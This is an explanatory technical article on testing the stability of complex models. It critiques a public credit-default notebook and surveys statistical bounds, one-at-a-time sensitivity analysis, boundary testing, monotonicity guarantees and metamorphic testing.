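# Testing the stability of complex models: a few boundary cases versus automated sensitivity analysis

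## What stability testing is, and a credit model that was tested four times

Stability testing means deliberately changing a model's inputs, running the model again, and checking that its output changes only as much as it should. The model might predict whether a borrower will default, estimate a patient's risk of falling ill, or choose the best answer to a written question. Complex models need this testing because nobody can predict from their internals how they will respond to new inputs. Simple models hardly need it, because their formulas show how the output will respond to any change.

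The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is for large banks, defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A tester can treat the model as a function f. Its input x is a row of values describing one case, with one value for each variable, such as age, credit limit or latest repayment status. Its output f(x) is a score, often a probability between 0 and 1.

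To turn the score into a decision, somebody must also choose a threshold t, so that the lender refuses when f(x) is above t and lends otherwise. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to a Python library for machine learning, illustrates the difference with a weather forecast, where estimating the chance of rain is a separate problem from deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library's cut-off of 0.5 is only a default. Physicians looking for tumours would want a much lower one, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary test. A tester therefore has to watch both the score and the decision. With a threshold of 0.5, a score can rise from 0.10 to 0.40 without changing the decision, or from 0.49 to 0.51 and reverse it.

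A perturbation is a deliberate change to one or more variables of a row. The tester runs the model on the perturbed copy, x′, and checks how far its score is from that of the unchanged base row, f(x′) − f(x), and whether both scores fall on the same side of t. A model is stable if the size and direction of its output changes are within what a stated requirement allows. The requirement may allow large changes, since a credit score that ignored missed payments would be useless.

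A stable model can still be wrong. In *Sensitivity Analysis*, the data scientist Patrick Hall (2017) tested a model of house prices on the house with the lowest predicted price. The house had sold for $39,300, but the model predicted about $65,600. When Hall lowered the house's quality score and moved it to another neighbourhood, among other changes, the prediction fell to about $50,500. Hall judged this somewhat stable, but added that it was not particularly good news when the original prediction was so far off.

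Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's outputs respond to changed inputs. Hall and Burt (2019), in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*, also call it what-if analysis, in which you simulate data that interest you and see what the model predicts for them. A person can do this by hand, one row at a time. Hall and Burt also list more structured versions, such as systematic searches for rows that provoke strange responses, plots of the output as one or more variables change, and tests with large volumes of random input. A sweep is an automated run of many perturbations over many rows, variables and combinations.

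### Three meanings of "boundary"

Hand-made tests usually start from "boundary" rows, but the word has different meanings. A boundary can be the end of an input's range. In the credit data described below, ages run from 21 to 79 and credit limits from 10,000 to 1,000,000 New Taiwan dollars, so a customer aged 79 is at a boundary. A boundary can also be the row with the lowest or highest predicted score in the data, which is what Hall means by "boundary testing". Or it can be the line between two decisions, where f(x) equals t, which is what Hall and Burt mean when they write about probing a model's decision boundaries.

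The difference matters because extreme inputs, extreme predictions and scores near the decision threshold can occur in different rows. The customer with the lowest default score in Hall's credit example was 41 years old and had a limit of 780,000 dollars, and neither figure is at the end of its range. Her score also put her about as far from a refusal as a customer can be. A customer who scores 0.22 when the threshold is 0.23 may have ordinary inputs and rank nowhere near the highest or lowest scores, yet a tiny change could reverse the lender's decision. From here on, a boundary case is a hand-picked row at an extreme of an input's range or of the model's predictions, and the decision threshold is the score that separates two decisions.

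### The credit-card model

The data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), a public record of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. Each customer's record has 23 inputs: credit limit, sex, education, marital status, age, and the repayment status, bill and payment for each of the six months from April to September 2005. The target is whether the customer defaulted on the next payment. Repayment status is −1 for a payment made on time, 1 for one month late, and so on up to 9 for nine or more months late.

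Hall (2017) used these data in a public notebook, a document that mixes running code with commentary, and kept it up to date until 2020. The notebook is a teaching example, not a bank's validation file. Hall describes it as a basic introduction, and *Practical Techniques for Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Hall, Gill and Chan, 2018) offered a notebook on the same technique as part of an introductory conference tutorial. Hall's notebook is useful here because its code, scores and reasoning are all public, which is rare for credit models.

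The model is a gradient boosting machine (GBM), which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a row (is the latest payment two months late? is the credit limit under 50,000?) that ends in a leaf holding a number. One small tree predicts badly. Google's *Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* explains that each new tree is trained to predict the error left by the trees before it, and the algorithm subtracts a fraction of that predicted error, perhaps a tenth, from the running total. For a yes-or-no outcome, the function 1/(1 + e^(−F(x))) then converts the total, F(x), into a probability.

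Two properties of such a model affect its stability. First, a tree gives the same number to every row in a leaf, so the score stays flat as an input changes, then jumps when the input crosses one of the tree's thresholds. Second, according to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, a tree with up to h successive splits can capture interactions among h variables, so the effect of a late payment may depend on the credit limit, the size of the last bill and several other inputs.

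Hall trained the first model on 21,060 customers and tested it on another 8,940, where it reached an AUC of 0.7804. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 would be guessing. The latest repayment status was by far the most important input. The model did worst on customers who paid on time and then suddenly defaulted, and on customers who were always late but never defaulted. To reduce these errors, Hall added a 24th input, the standard deviation of the six bills, and trained a second model with deeper trees, up to six questions instead of four. The AUC rose to 0.7825. Hall thought that data on customers' debt relative to income would help more, and would probably also make the model more stable by reducing its reliance on the latest repayment status.

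### Four tests and a verdict

The tests were quick. Hall sorted the test customers by score and wrote code to pick eleven: the lowest, the highest and nine spaced evenly between them. Hall tested only the lowest and the highest. For each, Hall first changed the recorded sex, which should have little effect if the model is fair. Hall then went back to the original row and changed the latest repayment status.

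| Customer | Base score | Sex changed to male | Latest repayment status changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored: woman, 41, credit limit 780,000 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.429 (from "no consumption" to two months late) |
| Highest-scored: woman, 59, credit limit 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.838 | 0.726 (from three months late to paid on time) |

Hall interprets the code −2, which is missing from the repository's published scale, as "no consumption." That reading is slightly odd, since this customer's monthly bills ran from about 21,000 to 183,000 dollars.

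Hall was content with the results of both changes of sex. The fall from 0.895 to 0.726 was noticeable, but it left the second customer well above the usual lending cut-offs. But Hall called the rise from 0.038 to 0.429, a marked change from a single variable, "problematic for numerous reasons".

Changing that one entry also turned the customer with the lowest score of all 8,940 into a predicted defaulter, which the commentary doesn't mention. H2O, the software that ran the model, prints a 0 or a 1 beside each score, and it printed 0 at 0.041 and 1 at 0.429. By default, according to its documentation page *Performance and Prediction*, H2O sets the threshold for printing a 1 where a measure called F1 is highest on the validation data. F1 balances the share of flagged customers who default against the share of defaulters whom the model flags. In a later version of the notebook, the threshold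 for a second model with the same settings is 0.228.

After this, the verdict comes as a surprise. From this small number of boundary cases, Hall concluded, the model "appears stable".

Hall calls four test cases "woefully inadequate" for real-world models, and recommends automated analysis across many variables, combinations of variables and rows for critical uses. Trying one alternative value for each of the 23 original inputs, in each of the 8,940 test rows, would take 205,620 runs without testing any combinations. Hall made four runs, each changing a single input. Even if the model had passed all four, that would have been weak evidence about the untested rows.

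### Two flaws in the published tests

A bigger sweep would not have cured everything, because two problems lie in how the four tests were set up.

One is a slip in the code. According to the commentary, the base scores come from the new, more accurate model. The code does compute the new model's scores, under the name preds2, but the next line attaches preds1, the scores from the first model. The perturbed rows then go through the second model. Write f₁ for the first model and f₂ for the second, and each published difference is really a sum:

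f₂(x′) − f₁(x) = (f₂(x′) − f₂(x)) + (f₂(x) − f₁(x))

The first part is the effect of the changed input, which the test was meant to measure. The second is the disagreement between the two models about an unaltered customer. The notebook gives only the total, so a reader cannot separate them.

Hall (2020) avoids the mix-up in a version published for a university course, which scores both base and perturbed rows with the second model. Different customers now have the lowest and highest scores. The lowest-scored is a man of 42, whose score moves from 0.038 to 0.037 with a change of sex and to 0.589 with a two-month payment delay. The highest-scored is a man of 55, whose score moves from 0.907 to 0.908 with a change of sex and to 0.672 with a payment on time. The large jump after a late payment therefore persists without the mix-up and is even larger, though for a different customer.

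The sex result for the 59-year-old woman is much less reliable, because the published numbers don't show whether changing her sex raised or lowered her score. The reported drop of 0.057 would be a modest effect, but the clean run found effects of about 0.001 at both extremes. The two notebooks use the same data split, random seed and settings and reach the same AUC, so the second model is presumably the same in both. Its highest score for any test customer is 0.907, so the woman's correct base score could be anything up to that. If it was close to 0.838, changing her sex did almost nothing, and if it was lower, the change raised her score.

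This mistake is easy to make because the two names differ by one character. Automation would not have caught it, because a sweep built on the same line of code would have repeated the error in every result. Comparing f₂(x) with f₂ of an unperturbed copy of x should give exactly zero, so that check would have exposed the error.

The other flaw is that Hall set no pass mark beforehand. Hall describes the changes as "relatively small" or "very large" only after the scores are in, and doesn't connect those descriptions to the verdict. One can defend the jump to 0.429 because, as Hall notes, people who miss their most recent payments are likely to default soon, and a lender may want the score to react sharply. One can also object that six months without a recorded delay and a very high credit limit should count for more than one new entry. Hall could have made either view the requirement by writing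 it down before the run.

Whether a customer passes can also depend on whether the change in score is measured in absolute terms or as a percentage of the base score. If we take the published results for sex at face value, the first customer's score moved by 0.003 and the second's by 0.057, about 20 times as much, but both moved by 6 or 7 per cent of the base score. A limit of 0.05 in either direction would pass only the first customer, while a limit of 10 per cent would pass both.

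The later notebook better illustrates the problem with having no pass mark. A late payment added 0.55 to the lowest-scored customer's default probability, compared with 0.39 in the earlier notebook. Hall again called the change problematic but again concluded, in the same words, that the model appears stable.

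## How little a few passing cases show, and when they are enough

Even if Hall had set a requirement beforehand, drawn four tests at random from all the possible ones, and seen the credit model pass all four, the model could still fail more than half of the possible tests.

### What a clean run rules out

A test fails if the output changes by more than the requirement allows, or in the wrong direction. Let p be the failure rate, the share of all possible tests that would fail. A randomly drawn test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a failure rate of 30 per cent still passes four such draws with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent.

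To turn a clean run into a bound, the tester looks for the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If four randomly drawn cases all pass, the tester can reject any failure rate above about 52.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because at those rates four passes in a row would have less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. The test cannot reject lower rates at that confidence level.

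For larger samples, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a given operation, provided they have had at least 30 or so patients. With four tests, the rule gives 75 per cent, which is well above the exact value.

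| Clean random tests | Exact 95% bound on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/n | Chance that a model with a 1% failure rate passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 75% | 96% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 82% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | practically zero |

The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate the tester wants to rule out and hardly at all on how many tests are possible. In the credit example, 299 random draws from the 205,620 single-input tests, with no failures, would be enough to put the failure rate below 1 per cent. That takes little work, but a rate just under 1 per cent could still mean about 2,000 failing changes, and the tester wouldn't know where any of them were. The draws must also be independent, and several perturbed copies of the same row are not.

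Whether a bound is good enough depends on the tolerance. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a test of whether an automated evaluator admits signals where none exist. The evaluator admitted none in 20 components, which puts an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the rate of false admissions. The tolerance, fixed in advance, was 20 per cent, so 20 tests were enough for the evaluator to pass, though the paper does not extend the claim to kinds of component absent from the sample. For a lender that can tolerate wrong reversals in only one decision in a thousand, 20 tests would be far too few.

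Bayesian statisticians object that the bound leaves out everything the tester knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for expressing that knowledge as a prior distribution over the failure rate and reporting the whole updated distribution, because a deliberately cautious upper limit can mislead when used in a later decision. The objection is fair, but four clean tests are still weak evidence. A tester who starts with every failure rate equally likely has a 95 per cent upper limit of 45 per cent after four clean tests. An optimistic tester, whose prior density is proportional to (1 − p)^98 for failure rate p, starts with an upper limit of 2.98 per cent and ends at 2.87 per cent, so nearly all of that confidence came from the prior.

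### Why hand-picked cases do not earn the bound

The formula works because the tests are chosen at random. If failures are common, a random draw will probably include one. When a person picks rows by a rule, such as the lowest and highest scores, repeating the procedure produces the same two rows. The model could then pass every time even if it failed on every customer between them.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a general form of this argument for safety tests of language models. Let Q be the distribution the tests are drawn from and P the distribution of cases that arise in use. If the model passes all n tests drawn from Q, this bounds its failure rate under Q. Without an assumption linking Q to P, it puts no upper limit on the failure rate under P, because all the failures could lie in a region that has very low probability under Q but contains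 nearly all the cases that arise in use.

Q and P often differ. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries that people had typed into chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the collections scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. These were ordinary queries, so the comparison doesn't show how close the collections are to real attacks, which their designers were aiming for. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which deals with tests for safety-related AI systems, likewise notes that developers' existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of operating conditions.

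Testing a credit model only on its most extreme scores biases the result toward stability, because those scores have the least room to move. The curve that converts the trees' total, F, into a probability is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Its slope at a score of s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.037 at 0.038, the score of Hall's safest customer. Adding 0.5 to the total raises that customer's score from 0.038 to 0.061, but it raises a score of 0.50 to 0.62, a change about five times as large. Small changes at the two extremes, like those Hall found for sex, are therefore to be expected even if the input mattered a good deal elsewhere.

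A tester can sample customers because they arrive with some real frequency, but nobody knows how often a recorded sex or repayment status will be wrong, or whether that is the right question. The tester therefore has to choose a distribution of changes, and the bound applies only to the failure rate under that distribution, so passing every test with tiny changes supports no claim about large ones.

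### Failures too rare to test for

The number of tests needed grows as 3/p, so very low failure rates soon become impossible to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli showed this at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for aircraft controls and similar systems, which were usually required to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a flight of one to ten hours.

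Butler and Finelli treated the software as a black box that receives K inputs per unit of time and fails on each with a constant probability p, so the chance of at least one failure in time t is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). If a system takes ten inputs a second, keeping its probability of failure over ten hours to 10⁻⁹ requires a p of no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but they thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

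Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. In one reanalysed experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, which is a generous assumption, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and waiting for the last of those faults to appear would take 340,000 years. Each repair also creates a new program, so the failure-free tests of the old one don't simply carry over.

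Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* to show that if a system has run for some period without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it will get through another period of the same length is only about one half. For discrete tests, if every failure rate is equally likely at the start, the chance that n clean tests will be followed by n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is 5/9 for four tests and gets closer to one half as n grows. So to be confident about a billion future runs, a tester needs far more than a billion past runs without failure, or evidence of some other kind.

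Airliners nevertheless fly very safely. Strigini (2025) returned to the problem in a talk, recalling that Littlewood had asked in the 1980s how Airbus could turn a required probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight into a claimed fact. Strigini answered that writing out the probabilistic argument can expose a claim as outlandish, yet also show that a similar claim may be provable. The provable claim is usually more modest, and it can be proved only after someone has found the evidence that the argument turns out to need.

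With a model that runs quickly, such as a credit model, testers run out of realistic data and rules for judging responses long before they run out of computing time. A lender doesn't need a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli allowed for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but answers quickly in testing. With one real input a month and a tenth of a second per test, their million years of testing would fall to 16 days. At a thousand runs a second, the three billion failure-free tests needed to bound a failure rate at one in a billion would take about five weeks. But the public data cover 30,000 customers, too few to supply three billion independent, realistic rows. The tester also needs a rule for deciding whether each response is acceptable.

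### What single changes leave out

All four of Hall's runs changed a single input and kept every other variable at its base value, a method called one-at-a-time testing. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, give two reasons for its appeal. Modellers trust their base point and don't like to stray far from it, and if only one input has moved, any change in the output must come from that input.

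The cost is that no test ever has two variables away from their base values together. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric argument for how much this leaves out. Rescale each of k variables so that its range has length 1. The possible inputs then fill a cube with sides of 1 (a square for two variables, a "hypercube" for more than three), and the base row sits at its centre. Moving one variable as far as it will go takes the tester half a unit from the centre, to the middle of a face. Every one-at-a-time point therefore lies inside the ball of radius ½ that just touches the faces, and none comes near a corner. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

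V(k) = π^(k/2) / (2^k · Γ(k/2 + 1))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, so that Γ(6) = 5! = 120. For two variables the share is π/4, or 0.785, and for three it is π/6, or 0.524. For ten it is 0.0025, so more than 99.7 per cent of the cube lies outside the ball. For the 23 original inputs of the credit model it comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly 5 parts in 10 billion.

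Even the ball's volume overstates what the tests cover, because they lie on k straight lines that cross at the centre, and lines have no volume. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the ball's volume "a very generous upper bound" on what such a cross covers.

Distance is a better measure than volume of how little one-at-a-time tests explore, because any finite set of points has zero volume, even a million points scattered at random through the cube. In a 23-dimensional unit cube with the base row at its centre, a randomly chosen point is typically about 1.4 units from the base row. That is nearly three times as far as the most extreme one-at-a-time test, which is 0.5 units away.

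The figures also depend on treating every part of the cube as equally important, but real data don't fill a cube. A customer's six monthly bills tend to resemble one another, so most combinations of six bills drawn separately would match no real customer. Many corners are also empty, such as the one where a customer of 21 has the largest credit limit on record. Some inputs, like sex, have only two values, so a ball represents them poorly. If the output depends on only three of the 23 inputs, the relevant share is 0.524, although the tester usually doesn't know which three in advance. The argument also concerns only a single base row. A tester who changes one input at a time in each of 8,940 real rows has 8,940 crosses, each centred on a real customer, and can see whether the same change has a different effect in different places. Saltelli and colleagues classify methods that repeat single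 changes at many points of the input space as global.

Nor does an unexplored region have to contain anything bad. Whether it does depends on interactions, meaning effects of two or more variables together that differ from the sum of their separate effects. The smallest example is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, tested around x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0

Changing x₁ alone gives x₁ · 0 = 0, and changing x₂ alone gives 0 · x₂ = 0, so the output stays at 0 no matter how many values the tester tries or how extreme they are. The output does change when both inputs change, since f(1, 1) is 1 and f(1, −1) is −1. A tester who changed only one input at a time could naturally but wrongly conclude that neither matters. If the base row had been (1, 1), changing x₁ from 1 to 2 would have doubled the output, so the choice of base row hides the effect here as much as the single changes do.

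Rules that join conditions with "and" have the same property. An imaginary credit model scores a customer at 0.8 if the latest payment is two months late and the credit limit is under 50,000, and at 0.1 otherwise. For a customer who pays on time and has a limit of 200,000, making the payment two months late or cutting the limit below 50,000 leaves the score at 0.1, but doing both raises it to 0.8. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), Saltelli's account for general readers, gives the example of a chemical reaction that explodes only at a particular combination of inputs.

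That article adds that single changes give good results only if the model is linear, but it is enough for the model to be additive, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_k(x_k), where each g can be nonlinear. The effect of changing all the inputs is then exactly the sum of the effects of the single changes, and a tester who has tried every relevant value of each input knows the whole function. Hall's second model is not additive, since each of its trees can combine up to six inputs. Even if each tree used only one input, the model would be additive only in the total F, before the conversion into a probability.

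### What a few cases can do

A few cases can still show that a model fails a requirement, without the tester having to estimate a distribution or compute a bound. If no late payment may raise a score by more than 0.3, one customer whose score rises by 0.39 after a late payment is enough to show the failure, however the tester found her.

A requirement about a rate is different, because it allows some failures. Kaur calculated how strongly 520 random tests would favour a failure rate of 0.5 per cent over one of 1 per cent. If no test fails, the results favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If one test fails, they still favour it by a factor of about 7, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. But if the choice is between 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, a single failure slightly favours the higher rate. So before calling a failing case decisive, the tester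 has to check whether the requirement forbids all failures or only limits their rate.

A well-chosen case can also find faults that random tests would take a very long time to find. The best numbers come from ordinary software, where boundary value analysis tests inputs at and just beside the edges of the ranges that a program should treat differently. Reid (1997), in *An Empirical Analysis of Equivalence Partitioning, Boundary Value Analysis and Random Testing*, compared this method with two others, using real faults reported in an operational avionics system of about 20,000 lines of code. Equivalence partitioning divides the inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and tests one from each, while random testing uses neither classes nor edges. Because a single set of tests per method might have succeeded by luck, Reid worked out every set of inputs that would satisfy each method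 and every input that would make the faulty module fail.

Boundary value analysis was more than twice as effective as equivalence partitioning. Random testing matched equivalence partitioning with eight tests per module, but needed around 50,000 per module to match boundary value analysis.

This helps explain an older dispute. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found that dividing up the inputs had little advantage over random sampling. Reid's figure of eight random tests is consistent with their finding about partitions, and the large advantage came from testing at the edges. *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020) reports early doubts in the literature about both partitions and boundaries, and later evidence in favour of boundaries. Still, the 50,000 comes from one system, and Reid's doctoral portfolio, *Software Component Testing*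 (1997), calls its results "obviously specific to the analysed system".

Boundary tests work on ordinary programs because programmers write comparisons by hand and get them slightly wrong. *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs* (2025) gives the typical fault as the off-by-one error, where a program uses a value one step above or below the correct one. The specification states where the edges are, so the tester knows where to look. In a boosted-tree model, a training algorithm sets the thresholds. A single tree six questions deep can have up to 63, scattered across the input ranges and usually far from the ends, so the 50,000 is not a reason to test the oldest customer or the lowest score. The closer equivalent of a boundary test would be to read the thresholds out of the trees and test just either side of each.

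The value of knowing where failures are likely does carry over. A credit officer may know that a certain code in the repayment history has two meanings, or that an earlier model overreacted to customers with one unusually large bill. Random sampling uses neither fact. Kaur shows how informative a test based on such knowledge could be. Suppose that an expert's procedure would expose an unstable model 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a stable one 10 per cent of the time. An unstable model would then pass with probability 0.1 and a stable one with probability 0.9, so one pass multiplies the odds of stability by nine. A passive test set would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much when distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent.

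Testers need to measure the 90 and the 10 per cent, but hardly any do. To measure the 90, the tester needs a model known to be bad. The paper on boundary inputs does the equivalent for software by planting six types of fault in working programs and counting how many faulty versions the tests catch. A credit team could do the same by training a few deliberately unstable models and checking whether its favourite cases expose them. Without such a trial, the expert's confidence in the cases is only an opinion. A hundred perturbations, each suggested by the result of the last, also count as only one result, because the expert has run the procedure once.

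A case that has exposed a failure is worth keeping. The team saves the row, its perturbation and the acceptable response as a regression test, and runs it again whenever somebody retrains the model or changes the code around it. Such tests take very little effort to run and give the same result each time on an unchanged model, so a new failure means that something has changed. Passing them shows only that the old faults haven't come back.

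### When two tests give the exact range

With the right guarantee about the model's form, a couple of tests can prove a claim about billions of rows. Suppose that the output never falls when any single input rises and the others stay put. Such a function is monotone (here, increasing) in every input. Let each input xᵢ vary between a lower end aᵢ and an upper end bᵢ, so that the permitted rows form a box, and let a be the corner with every input at its lower end and b the corner with every input at its upper end. Then for every row x in the box,

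f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b)

We can prove this by changing a into x one input at a time, replacing a₁ with x₁, then a₂ with x₂, and so on. Each replacement raises the input or leaves it the same, so the output never falls, and after k steps we have f(a) ≤ f(x). Changing x into b in the same way gives f(x) ≤ f(b). The range is exact because both corners belong to the box, so the model reaches both values. If the output falls as some input rises, as default risk might with the credit limit, the tester swaps the two ends of that input's range.

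A box with 23 inputs has 8,388,608 corners, but testing two opposite corners can be enough to show that a decision is stable. If both scores are on the same side of the decision threshold, no combination of permitted changes can reverse the decision. To test small changes, the tester puts a small box around each customer and runs the model at those two corners. This covers every combination of changes and takes 17,880 runs for the 8,940 test customers, less than a tenth of the 205,620 needed for one change per input.

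This argument depends on the guarantee, which must be built into the model. Some gradient boosting software can do this during training by forcing the score to rise, or to fall, as a chosen input increases. A smooth upward plot cannot replace the guarantee because it shows the trend along only one line. A run of tests that finds no violation supports only the kind of bound described earlier.

The guarantee must also cover the inputs that the tester changes, and some inputs in the credit data make this difficult. Marital status has no natural order, so it can't be monotone, and the tester has to hold it fixed or run the two corners again for each category. Repayment status has an order, but Hall interprets its lowest code, −2, as "no consumption", and a customer who doesn't use the card isn't obviously a better risk than one who uses it and pays on time. Hall also added the standard deviation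 of the six bills as an input. Raising a below-average bill usually reduces the standard deviation, while raising an above-average bill increases it, so a model could be monotone in all 24 of its columns and still not be monotone in the bills themselves.

If the real data fill only part of the box, the bounds still hold but may be too wide, because the corners may describe customers who can't exist. A wide range then doesn't prove that the model is unstable for real customers. The two scores also give only the range of the output, not how suddenly it changes. A score that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 across a large box may rise gradually or in one jump.

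A linear function, f(x) = c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + c_k x_k, is monotone in every input, with the direction given by the sign of each coefficient. If input i can move by up to dᵢ either way, the output can move by at most

|c₁|d₁ + |c₂|d₂ + … + |c_k|d_k

and it does move that far at two opposite corners. One base run and one changed run per input reveal all the coefficients, so one-at-a-time testing is complete here, as Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge when they exempt models that are "proven to be linear". Logistic regression, a standard method for credit scoring, puts a linear total through the same rising curve as the boosted trees. Its probabilities aren't linear, but they are monotone, so the two corners still give their exact range.

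A known maximum slope gives a weaker guarantee. If changing each input by at most h can never move the output by more than L·h, then one test at x shows that the output lies between f(x) − Lh and f(x) + Lh for every row within h of x. Here too the limit has to come from the model's construction, since the steepest slope a tester has observed may not be the steepest there is. A few tests can cover a small neighbourhood, but a large one can take far too many. Suppose that L is 1, each input runs from 0 to 1, and the tester wants to know the output everywhere to within 0.1. One input takes five tests, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Two inputs take 25, and 23 inputs take 5²³, which is about 12 million billion. Even this weaker guarantee is unavailable for Hall's models, because a score built from trees jumps at its thresholds and so has no maximum slope.

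## State what counts as a stable response

Running all 205,620 single-input tests on the credit model would produce 205,620 score differences, but without a written requirement, none of them would count as a pass or a failure. A tester could find the largest difference but would have to decide whether it was too large after seeing it, as Hall did with four differences.

A test usually can't require the model to give the right answer for a perturbed row, because nobody knows that answer. The public record shows whether a 41-year-old woman with a limit of 780,000 dollars defaulted on her next payment, but not whether she would have defaulted as a man or after a late payment. Even the right score for her actual record is unknown, because the model gives a probability and the record shows only whether she defaulted. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of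 checking whether an output is correct. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the correct output may also be ambiguous or too expensive to obtain.

### A relation instead of an answer

Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by requiring a relation between two outputs instead of a particular value for either. T. Y. Chen and two colleagues proposed it in 1998. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, illustrates it with squaring: you may not know the square of a number, but you do know that its negative must have the same square. The tester takes a source input x, transforms it into a follow-up input x′, runs the program on both and checks a rule of the form

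if R_in(x, x′), then R_out(f(x), f(x′))

where R_in describes how the inputs differ and R_out how the outputs should compare. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, defines the test as a true-or-false expression that a computer can evaluate. It reports a fault when the input relation holds and the output relation doesn't. Nobody has to label anything, so one rule works for any number of rows. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 relations, and on average 18 per cent failed.

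A badly chosen relation will produce false alarms on the same scale. When the group checked 937 of the reported failures by hand, only about 62 per cent were real. Some paraphrases had changed the meaning of the text, and some pairs of outputs differed but were both acceptable. With a table of numbers, the tester knows exactly what has changed, but the expected relation may still be wrong for some rows. For example, the relation "a higher credit limit must not raise the predicted risk" can be wrong because a customer with a higher limit can also run up more debt.

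*Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026), on models that stand in for physics simulations, therefore proposes screening relations before running them. Each relation that is kept gets a written record of its source cases, transformation, metric, threshold, exclusions and rule for reaching a verdict. Besides pass and fail, the verdicts include "skip", "out of relation domain" and "inconclusive". These extra verdicts matter in the credit data too, because a customer whose repayment status is already 9, the top of the scale, can't be moved to a later payment. A sweep that leaves the row unchanged and records a pass will make the model look better than it is.

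Passing every relation doesn't prove that a program is correct. A program that returned 7 for every number would pass the squaring test. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing trained decision policies, describes these relations as necessary but not sufficient.

### Four kinds of requirement

Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, start from what users need and derive the technical requirements from that. A lender might need to be sure that it refuses nobody because of their sex. The tester then turns this into a formula:

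f(x′) = f(x) whenever x′ differs from x only in recorded sex

This requirement allows no change in the score. In Hall's clean run, the customers with the lowest and highest scores both fail it, even though changing the sex input moved their scores by only about 0.001. If the lender only needs the effect to be negligible, it can allow a difference of, say, 0.005, and both customers pass.

The lender could also remove sex from the inputs, and the model would then pass the no-change test automatically. But the test covers only the direct effect of the recorded entry, so a model can pass it and still treat men and women differently through other inputs. Adel and colleagues warn that after developers remove race from the inputs, deep models can infer it quite precisely from neighbourhood and address.

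A direction requirement says which way the output may move. For example, a later payment must not lower the predicted risk:

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and all other inputs are the same

*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) calls this weak monotonicity and tests it on pairs of rows. A small example in the paper shows that a model can violate it even when the training data do not. A decision tree sets loan size from income, number of children and the length of the applicant's current contract. In the five training rows, a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan, and the tree classifies all five correctly. Yet it assigns a high loan to an applicant with an income of 30,000 dollars and a contract length of 9, and only a medium loan to the same applicant with a length of 10.

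Direction requirements can also compare two changes with each other. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, argue that a long delay should count for more than a short one, and a recent delay for more than an old one. If a is the number of long delays and b the number of short ones, then adding c long delays must raise the risk at least as much as adding c short ones:

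f(a, b + c) ≤ f(a + c, b)

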